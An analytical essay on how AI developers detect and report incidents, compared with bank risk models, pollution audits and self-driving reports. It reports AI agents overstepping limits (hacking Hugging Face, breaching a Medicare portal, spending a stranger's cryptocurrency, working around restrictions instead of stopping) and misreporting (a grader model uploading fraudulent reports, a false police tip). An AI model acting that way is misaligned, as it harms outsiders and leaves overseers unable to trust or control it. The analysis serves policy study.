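An incident reaches a regulator only if the company notices it, judges that it fits the definition and decides to report it. The number of reports is therefore the number of events multiplied by three fractions, one for each step. Suppose a developer's AI agents misbehave 1,000 times in a year. The developer detects 10% of these events, judges that 20% of those detected fit the definition and reports half of those, so it files ten reports. The next year, better training cuts the misbehaviour by 30% and better monitoring doubles the detection rate. The developer now files 14 reports, 40% more, although its agents misbehave less often.

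A law can fix the definition, and penalties can raise the share of incidents that companies report. Detection is mostly up to the company.

### What triggers a report

Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
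- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

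The New York State Legislature copied these definitions into the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act instead covers serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 73 |
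|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Models above 10^26 training operations | The same, from 1 January 2027 | High-risk AI systems |
| Report goes to | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The national authority where the incident happened |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 15 days after the provider becomes aware |
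| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The same | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| The developer judges | Whether deception "materially increased" the risk | The same, and when its belief became reasonable | Whether the system caused the harm, and whether the harm was serious |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. The law doesn't specify whether a developer discovers an incident when it notices the event or when it concludes that the event qualifies, so a slow internal review could delay the deadline. New York largely avoids this problem because its 72 hours can start once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Neither state sets a deadline for noticing the event. As in Dye's disclosure model, a company that doesn't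 look for incidents has nothing to disclose, although both states require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents.

Any developer of a frontier model must report incidents, but the states can fine only large developers for failing to do so.

New York nearly had a much broader rule. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, the original RAISE Act covered events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Legislators replaced that definition with California's in March 2026. The old definition would probably cover several of this year's incidents that the new one leaves out.

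Article 73 has had little effect so far. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

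Would rules like these catch the incidents they are meant to catch? Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. Their question was whether an incident needed an international response, which is a higher bar than whether a company should report it. The criteria ask, in order:

1. whether AI was a cause
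2. whether a legal exclusion applies, for example for military use
3. whether the event needs immediate escalation whatever the harm so far, as with help towards a biological weapon, stolen weights or loss of control
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together
5. what kind of harm occurred, and how severe it was
6. whether containing it requires several countries to cooperate
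7. whether it did irreversible damage with effects across borders
8. whether it was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents leaves its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
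| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Police in India stop an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| An army uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly doesn't alert authorities to a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence runs influence campaigns with AI | Escalate |
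| A linked network plants propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria exclude the school shooting because AI was a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of it. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations, but under this definition a company's failure to pass on a warning doesn't count as an AI incident.

Gomez and colleagues also identified four features of existing rules that lead to missed incidents.

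Most reporting triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer may detect the theft of a model's weights and never learn what the thieves did with the model. Gomez and colleagues describe SB 53 as covering weight theft that results in death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower chapter. The reporting duty covers weight theft only when somebody dies or is injured, so a theft that causes only property damage is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter but not under the chapter that sets the reporting duty.

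Most rules also apply to each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole pattern rates 4 or 5. A rule applied to each image separately would never trigger a report.

Some legal thresholds are hard to apply in practice. To use the EU's fundamental rights trigger, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. California's numbers are much clearer, but they leave a gap. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users without reaching 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. (One injury is enough if it results from weight theft or loss of control, so the gap is smaller for those events.)

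The rules are also written for single events that start and end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show warning signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. Nobody can say when such an incident began, and the rules would require either constant reports or none.

For continuing harms like this, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which banks already use for fraud losses. Developers would agree on common categories of harm, measure their rates continuously and report when a rate moves outside a set range. For example, a developer with a normal rate of 70 cases per 100,000 users might have to report if the rate stayed above 90 for two weeks.

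Chance would rarely trigger a false alarm at this scale, because a weekly count of 500,000 varies by only about 0.14% if the cases are independent. A sudden move would almost always reflect a real change in users or a change in how the developer classifies conversations. The latter is a serious weakness, because the developer runs the classifier and could lower the rate by making it stricter. A harmful but steady level would also never leave the range. Gomez and colleagues recognise part of the problem, warning that without common definitions developers will set their own baselines.

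A more basic limitation of the stress test is that Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and made the judgements. Their account of severity is also inconsistent. They report that the deepfake and psychological harm cases both passed the severity test, which requires level 4, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category. Both seem to have qualified only because the assessors considered factors outside the scale. The exercise also tests only the rules, on the assumption that somebody knows about the incident and applies the criteria in good faith. Yet Gomez and colleagues note that early signs of danger are mostly visible to developers, who have the least incentive to report them.

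### OpenAI's nineteen cases

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents acting without authorisation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company set up the disclosure page after its agents hacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

In early September, Reuters reported another incident, which OpenAI had not disclosed, in which the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). About two weeks later, on 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. These were the first reports under the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI also introduced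 a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The timing suggests that outside exposure made OpenAI act sooner, though it must have been working on a framework like this for longer than two weeks.

Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four it added in October all dated from June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

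If discovery usually takes two or three months, most events from August and September would not yet have been on the page in mid-October, so these dates don't show that OpenAI's agents misbehaved most in early summer and then improved. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should increase the number of cases it finds, and blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should reduce the number that happen. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to publish how much activity it monitored each month and search old and new logs with the same detector.

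None of the cases Forlini describes involved death or injury, so California's triggers for weight theft and loss of control don't seem to apply. The cases also didn't cause damage close to the scale of a catastrophic risk. OpenAI marked two of the October cases "critical", but the company's own label doesn't make them critical safety incidents under the law.

The deception trigger is harder to rule out. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. The evaluation apparently wasn't designed to provoke deception, so the exclusion for such tests may not apply. The developer would still have to decide whether the model had deceived it in order to subvert its controls, and whether the behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could honestly answer no to either question, and because California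 exempts these reports from public records law, outsiders can't see whether it filed one anyway.

The models may also have been too small for the law to cover. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said relying on the threshold of 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. McCandlish works for a competitor and acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so this is second-hand evidence about OpenAI's models. Even with a lower threshold, the hack would still have had to meet one of the four triggers.

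In the same remarks, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish has since clarified that this includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Most of these models therefore appear to fall outside California's incident reporting duty, regardless of how they behave. A commenter on the post notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the 10^26 threshold. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

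### A Medicare portal and a police tip line

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

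No law appears to have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government sooner. A data breach with minor effects doesn't meet California's definition of a reportable incident, and New York's law was not yet in force. Australia's data breach scheme places the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the personal information, not on whoever gained access to it. That works for an ordinary hack, where the intruder won't report the breach. An agency can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, but here the intruder belonged to an identifiable company that could have warned the victim.

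Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It found that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

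In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam, so it probably wasted little police time, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) covered the case.

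California's reporting duty almost certainly didn't apply. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's line of small models, so it is very unlikely to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and a false tip that nobody acted on isn't one of the four triggers. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models, but only if the incidents would otherwise qualify.

The two companies' disclosures can't show whose agents behave worse, because each company decided what counted as an unintended action, which logs to search and how to group events into cases. Both told the public about embarrassing behaviour that they apparently could have kept quiet, which counts in their favour. But both took months to find events that affected outsiders. A reporting deadline like California's wouldn't have helped them find the events sooner, because it starts only once an event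 is discovered.

### A decade of self-driving car reports

Self-driving car testing has the longest public record of companies counting their own AI failures. Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to record disengagements, and it publishes their annual reports. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology has failed, or because safe operation requires the test driver to take over immediately. Companies have a lot of discretion in judging when safe operation requires a takeover.

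Google's first report, *Self-Driving Car Testing Report on Disengagements of Autonomous Mode* (2015), covered about 424,000 miles and listed 341 disengagements. The software detected a failure in 272 of them, and the driver took over for safety in the other 69. Google said its cars had switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times, but that most of these events were routine. It replayed drivers' interventions in a simulator to judge whether they had been necessary. This method is sensible, since cautious drivers should take over more often than they strictly need to, but it also means the reported figure could improve because the simulator changed.

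Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the definition of a disengagement can affect the reported rate. Apple gave a rate of about one disengagement for every 1.1 miles, one of the worst reported that year. But in a letter to the DMV, it said that in July it had started counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. Counted that way, the rate was about one disengagement for every 2,000 miles. The two figures cover different periods, so the cars may also have improved, but they are unlikely to have improved more than a thousandfold. Because Apple disclosed the change in definition, readers could see that it explained most of the difference.

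Researchers have struggled to use this record. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements*, analysed the reports from 2014 to 2017, described the data as fragmented and identified several shortcomings in the regulations. Comparisons are difficult even when the definitions match, because cars disengage less often on empty suburban roads than in city centres. Kyle Vogt, the co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, made this argument in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020). The argument is sound, although Vogt had an interest in making it because Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco.

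Publishing the rate may even have made testing less safe, because a test driver who knows that every takeover will count against the company has a reason to wait a moment longer before taking over. There is little public evidence of how often drivers did this.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with data on system failures, vehicles stuck in the road and hard braking. Some of these are easier to define because they don't depend on what the driver was thinking. Hard braking, for example, can be defined as braking above a set force, although a company could still lower its count by choosing easier roads.

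Crash reports have a different problem, because some companies detect crashes much better than others. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Its first data release, in 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the numbers to compare manufacturers, partly because some cars transmit crash data automatically, while other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if a customer complains. Tesla also had far more of these cars on the road than most of its competitors, so its high count may owe much to fleet size and good detection. The release did not include the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

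### What Cruise left out

Cruise had a clear duty to report its worst crash, but its initial reports to NHTSA left out the most important part, that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise staff already knew about the dragging. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco had hit the pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over.

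The DMV said that Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the car moved again, and it suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the company had tried to play the full video to regulators but had internet problems, and that its staff had relied on the video instead of mentioning the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them.

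In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and California's utilities regulator had fined the company $112,500. The penalties total about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

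Under most definitions, the crash would have counted as one incident whether or not Cruise mentioned the dragging, so a tally of reports would not have revealed the omission. Investigators found the omission because there was a victim, a video and a second source of information, none of which is guaranteed when an AI agent misbehaves inside a company's own systems.

### Why companies avoid writing incidents down

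Even a company that wants to learn from its failures has reason to be careful about recording them. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. A better account is more useful to the people suing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

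McGregor observes that many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm. An outsider who counted only documents with "incident" in the title would miss them, so the number of recorded incidents is a poor guide to how much a company knows.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed reporting in other safety-critical industries and found that fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. They also found that systems for learning from failures and systems for punishing them tend to need opposite designs. Purely voluntary reporting has drawbacks too. In American healthcare, it has missed incidents and produced data that can't be compared, according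 to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests, but neither exemption mentions lawsuits, so a developer can't be sure that a report will stay out of court. Both states also fine large developers that fail to report. The fine is a reason to file when an event clearly qualifies, but in a borderline case a cautious lawyer could argue that filing concedes that the event was critical, particularly since the developer is asked on the form to explain why it qualifies.

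McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This would probably make products safer, and it is more realistic than asking companies to volunteer evidence against themselves. But it could leave regulators with a list of improvements and no record of the failures that prompted them.

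## Field and natural experiments in other regulated industries

After 2007, the largest German banks underestimated how often their corporate borrowers would default, but only on loans where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. Evidence this direct is rare for AI developers and data centres, because outsiders seldom have a second figure to compare with the one a firm reports. Researchers who study banks and polluters have often had a second figure, and sometimes they could run an experiment.

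### German banks that rated their own borrowers

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The international Basel rules used to require 8 euros of capital for each 100 lent on almost every unsecured loan to a company. From 2007, a revision called Basel II let banks build models that estimate each borrower's probability of default over the next year, and hold less capital against loans to borrowers who look safe. This gave banks much the same discretion that AI developers have over their thresholds, though with closer supervision. For example, a German bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it.

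Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change using the German central bank's credit register. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the model-based rules, and they moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank therefore reported default probabilities both for loans where the estimate determined its capital requirement and for loans where it didn't. The table gives averages for 2008 to 2012, from about 297,000 yearly loan records.

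| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The interest rates are the most awkward figures for the banks, which charged more for the loans they reported as safer. This suggests that they knew about the extra risk. (Behn and colleagues had to reconstruct the interest rates from other data and could do so for only about 12,000 records.)

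The averages could still mislead if banks moved certain kinds of borrower first. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from at least two of the banks, one that had moved its loan to the new rules and one that had not. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at banks where it affected the capital requirement. Correcting a typical estimate by that much would raise the requirement by about 13% to 17%.

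A flawed model could also produce low estimates, but an unintentional error shouldn't depend on how much the bank gains from it. Required capital rises fastest with default probability for the safest borrowers, so a small understatement saves the most capital on their loans. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by reported default probability and calculated how much capital the actual default rates would have required.

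| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100 unsecured, as reported | Capital per €100 unsecured, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Sorting loans by the reported figure exaggerates this pattern, because estimates that are too low by chance tend to fall in the lowest group. Chance alone would also make the estimates in the highest group too high, yet actual defaults exceeded the reported probability in all four groups. Banks that were short of capital, and so had more to gain, also reported lower probabilities than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year.

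The winner's curse is a more innocent explanation. A company tends to borrow from the bank that offers the best terms, which is often the bank whose model is most optimistic about it. The best of several benchmark scores is too high for the same reason, and neither case requires bad faith. The timing fits this explanation, because the underestimates were worse for loans granted in the year after the reform than in the year before, and banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. But the timing would be the same if a bank deliberately lowered only its new estimates, where supervisors had no earlier figure to compare. Behn and colleagues accept that the winner's curse may have contributed, but they cite the interest rates as evidence that the banks knew their estimates were too low, though they don't accuse anyone of fraud.

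By the paper's rough calculation, using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the banks held against the unsecured part of these loans. Supervisors examined the models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates, so they could easily have missed the pattern.

### Different estimates for the same loan

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, made a similar comparison using syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one borrower and each reports its own estimate of the risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other members of their syndicates, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. In a 2014 version, Plosser and Santos put the difference in the reported probability of default at up to one percentage point across a bank's loan portfolio.

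Some disagreement between banks about the risk of the same loan is normal. In 2013 the Federal Reserve Board published a comparison of nine banks that held some of the same loans. The banks' estimates of default probability differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links disagreement among banks in a loan syndicate partly to differences between their credit models.

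Plosser and Santos have two good reasons to think that incentives also matter. First, their result holds when they compare each bank with itself as its capital changes, which rules out the explanation that some banks have permanently optimistic models. Second, low-capital banks' estimates explained loan prices less well than other banks' estimates did. If low-capital banks reported less risk because they knew their borrowers better, we would expect their estimates to explain prices better.

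### Trading losses as a check on reported risk

Banks also report their trading risk, using a figure called value-at-risk. This is usually the daily loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days, so if the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days. These days, called exceptions, occur often enough for supervisors to check the bank's own prediction against them. Supervisors have no such frequent outcome for checking firms' predictions under AI safety frameworks.

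Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. In their first draft, from 2014, they estimated that a fall of one standard deviation tripled the number. Underreporting was most frequent when risk was high across the whole financial system. According to the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), the reported figures were least informative when accuracy mattered most.

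A model built in good faith on data from calm markets would also fail in a crisis, when banks lose capital. To distinguish this from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues used a quirk in the rules. According to their slides, a bank's capital charge is its value-at-risk times a multiplier that depends on its exceptions over the past year, so the expected benefit of underreporting jumps at certain points. They found that the jump supported a causal link between underreporting and the incentive to save capital, since an outdated model would not be expected to fail more often when the bank would gain from underreporting. Sizova also found evidence of underreporting in a larger data set.

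The multiplier was a weak deterrent. Under the original Basel rules it was 3 for a bank with up to four exceptions and rose in steps to 4 for ten or more. An honest bank that reported a value-at-risk of €100 million would hold €300 million of capital against it. A bank with the same risk that reported €70 million would have about 13 exceptions a year, if its results followed a bell curve, and would get the highest multiplier, but it would still hold only €280 million. Supervisors could also make the bank fix its model, which made under-reporting less attractive than in this example.

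A bank can also weaken the check on its models. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models against profits that included fees and commissions. This income offsets trading losses and hides some exceptions, so a bad model can pass.

### What the Basel output floor changed

The Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, agreed in 2017 to limit banks' discretion. According to Behn and colleagues, the changes raised the minimum default probability that a bank can use, gave more detailed rules for making estimates, and introduced an output floor. The floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. The bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine that requirement, must be at least 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

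With a standard requirement of 8 euros per 100, the floor would be 5.80. If it applied only to the safest group of German loans, it would raise the capital against them from 1.90 to 5.80, close to the 6.10 that actual defaults implied. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank could still hold 1.90 against those loans if its other assets kept the total high enough.

Once a bank reaches the floor, it can't lower its required capital any further by understating risk, but it also can't lower it by choosing safer borrowers within a standard category. Critics had made the same complaint about the original Basel rules, under which riskier loans in a category earned more interest but required the same capital. The current rules, Basel III, also replace banks' own estimates of losses after a default with fixed values for some types of loan. Folpmers (2023) uses European Banking Authority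 data to argue that the banks' own method may be better.

Behn and colleagues' data end in 2012, so they can't show whether the floor reduces underreporting. Countries are still revising the rules, and American regulators proposed a new package of capital requirements in March 2026, according to an article on Columbia Law School's blog.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

An outside audit may be worth very little if the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants in its sample paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit under this system. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry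 out, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
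- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. The auditors there had reported 73% of their readings for particulates (soot and dust) as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and only 7% as above it. In the repeat readings, 19% fell in that band and 59% were above the limit. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the repeat readings would also have clustered just inside the limit. Many of the auditors' figures were probably invented, which is worse than gaming in the sense used here.

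Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this to about 5%. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings, so some false reporting remained. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from selecting more honest auditors.

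Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of lower water pollution. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if extreme readings are capped.

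The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

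### Why no single reform gets the credit

All the plants in the new system got every part of it, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would do little alone. An auditor could pocket higher pay, or share it with the plant, if nobody checked the readings. Checks would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

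The best clue about the effect of any single part of the new system comes from paying auditors for accuracy. When this began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system relative to the others. But it began at all of those plants at once, so another change at that time could have caused some of the rise.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, although the benefits depend on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors could eventually start colluding with the people who check them.

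### Automatic monitors in China and inspectors in Norway

China's central government used to rely on air pollution figures from city officials, who had reason to make their air look clean. It addressed this problem by automating the monitors, with cities switching on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) ran 654 comparisons of readings from just before and just after a switch.

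Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately after the switch to automatic monitors and stayed higher. The air is very unlikely to have become that much dirtier in city after city on the day each one switched, so the earlier reports were about 26% below what the automatic monitors would have recorded. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the old figures had led them to underestimate the danger.

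The switch changed both the equipment and how much control officials had over the data, so some of the 35% could come from the new equipment reading higher. In a 2020 version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. A difference in equipment wouldn't easily explain the link with income.

Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed a small experiment in which Norway's environmental regulator randomly assigned how it checked each firm, without the firms knowing that they were taking part. Inspectors who visited firms found more violations than firms reported in self-audits. Telle interprets the gap as evasion. Some of it may also reflect inspectors' skill, since a trained inspector can find problems that an honest manager would miss.

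Telle found that an inspection substantially improved a firm's later compliance, but announcing more frequent inspections had no effect. Telle attributes the lack of effect to the regulator's heavy use of warnings, which give a firm little reason to comply before an inspector arrives. The threat of inspection might work better where the first violation carries a real penalty.

### When the regulator writes the test

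Firms can game a fixed test even when regulators write it. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official fuel ratings of European cars with the fuel that drivers in the Netherlands actually used. The ratings came from a standard laboratory test that manufacturers had not chosen, but the gap between the ratings and real fuel use still widened sharply after European governments made a good rating more valuable.

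A manufacturer that knows a test's speeds and conditions in advance can tune its cars to them. Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that buyers gained overall, because gaming costs less than real improvement and manufacturers passed on some of the savings in lower prices. Those gains do little for a regulator trying to reduce emissions.

The fixed fuel test still had a big advantage because its ratings and drivers' actual fuel use were in the same units. Reynaert and Sallee could measure the gap between them because fuel records existed outside the test. Gujarat also had fixed limits and standard measuring methods, but these didn't prevent false reports until somebody repeated the readings. A second measurement that the firm doesn't control seems to matter at least as much as who writes the test.

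If a law fixed one benchmark for all AI models, developers would have good reason to train for it. Cohere's experiment with Chatbot Arena data showed how much such training can raise a score without improving a model's general knowledge.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Data centres are similar enough to factories for most of this evidence to apply. Energy and water are physical quantities, so an inspector can install a second meter or check the first one. The evidence from China suggests that automatic readings would help with the IT energy figure, which is harder to check against bills than a site's total. But the rules would still have to specify the measurement boundary, because an automatic meter in the wrong place will record the wrong quantity, however accurate it is.

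For AI models, the closest equivalent is the amount of computing used in training. In principle, an auditor could compare the developer's reported figure with chip logs and electricity use. That would help show which models the laws cover, but not whether those models are dangerous.

Outsiders can repeat a developer's capability tests, and in one respect this is easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a developer can preserve the exact version of the model it tested, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the colleges in Gujarat used the same methods as the auditors and sampled at the same places, while two AI evaluators may use different prompts, software and numbers of attempts. This may be why Anthropic and METR got such different scores from the same model. A gap between two scores is evidence of gaming only if the evaluators agreed on the method beforehand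 or the gaps consistently favour the developer.

Researchers could borrow the method used on syndicated loans. If several developers tested the same set of models, including one another's, researchers could check whether each developer's risk estimates were unusually low for its own models. Testing for dangerous capabilities would require a developer to give its rivals access to a version without safeguards, which it may have good reasons to refuse.

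The greatest difference between banks and AI developers is that banks' predictions can soon be checked against outcomes. Behn and colleagues could compare reported probabilities with thousands of defaults. Suppose ten AI developers each claim a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the true risk is 100 times higher. The expected rate would still be only one catastrophe every 100 years, so a long period without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the claims were honest.

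Smaller failures happen often enough to test predictions about them. A developer could predict how often its agents will take unauthorised actions, or how often users will get past its filters, and later publish the actual rates. This would be a reasonable test of its judgement, but not a direct test of its estimate of catastrophic risk. The developer would also do most of the counting, so it could miss failures or choose definitions that exclude them, much as some banks used fee income to hide trading losses.

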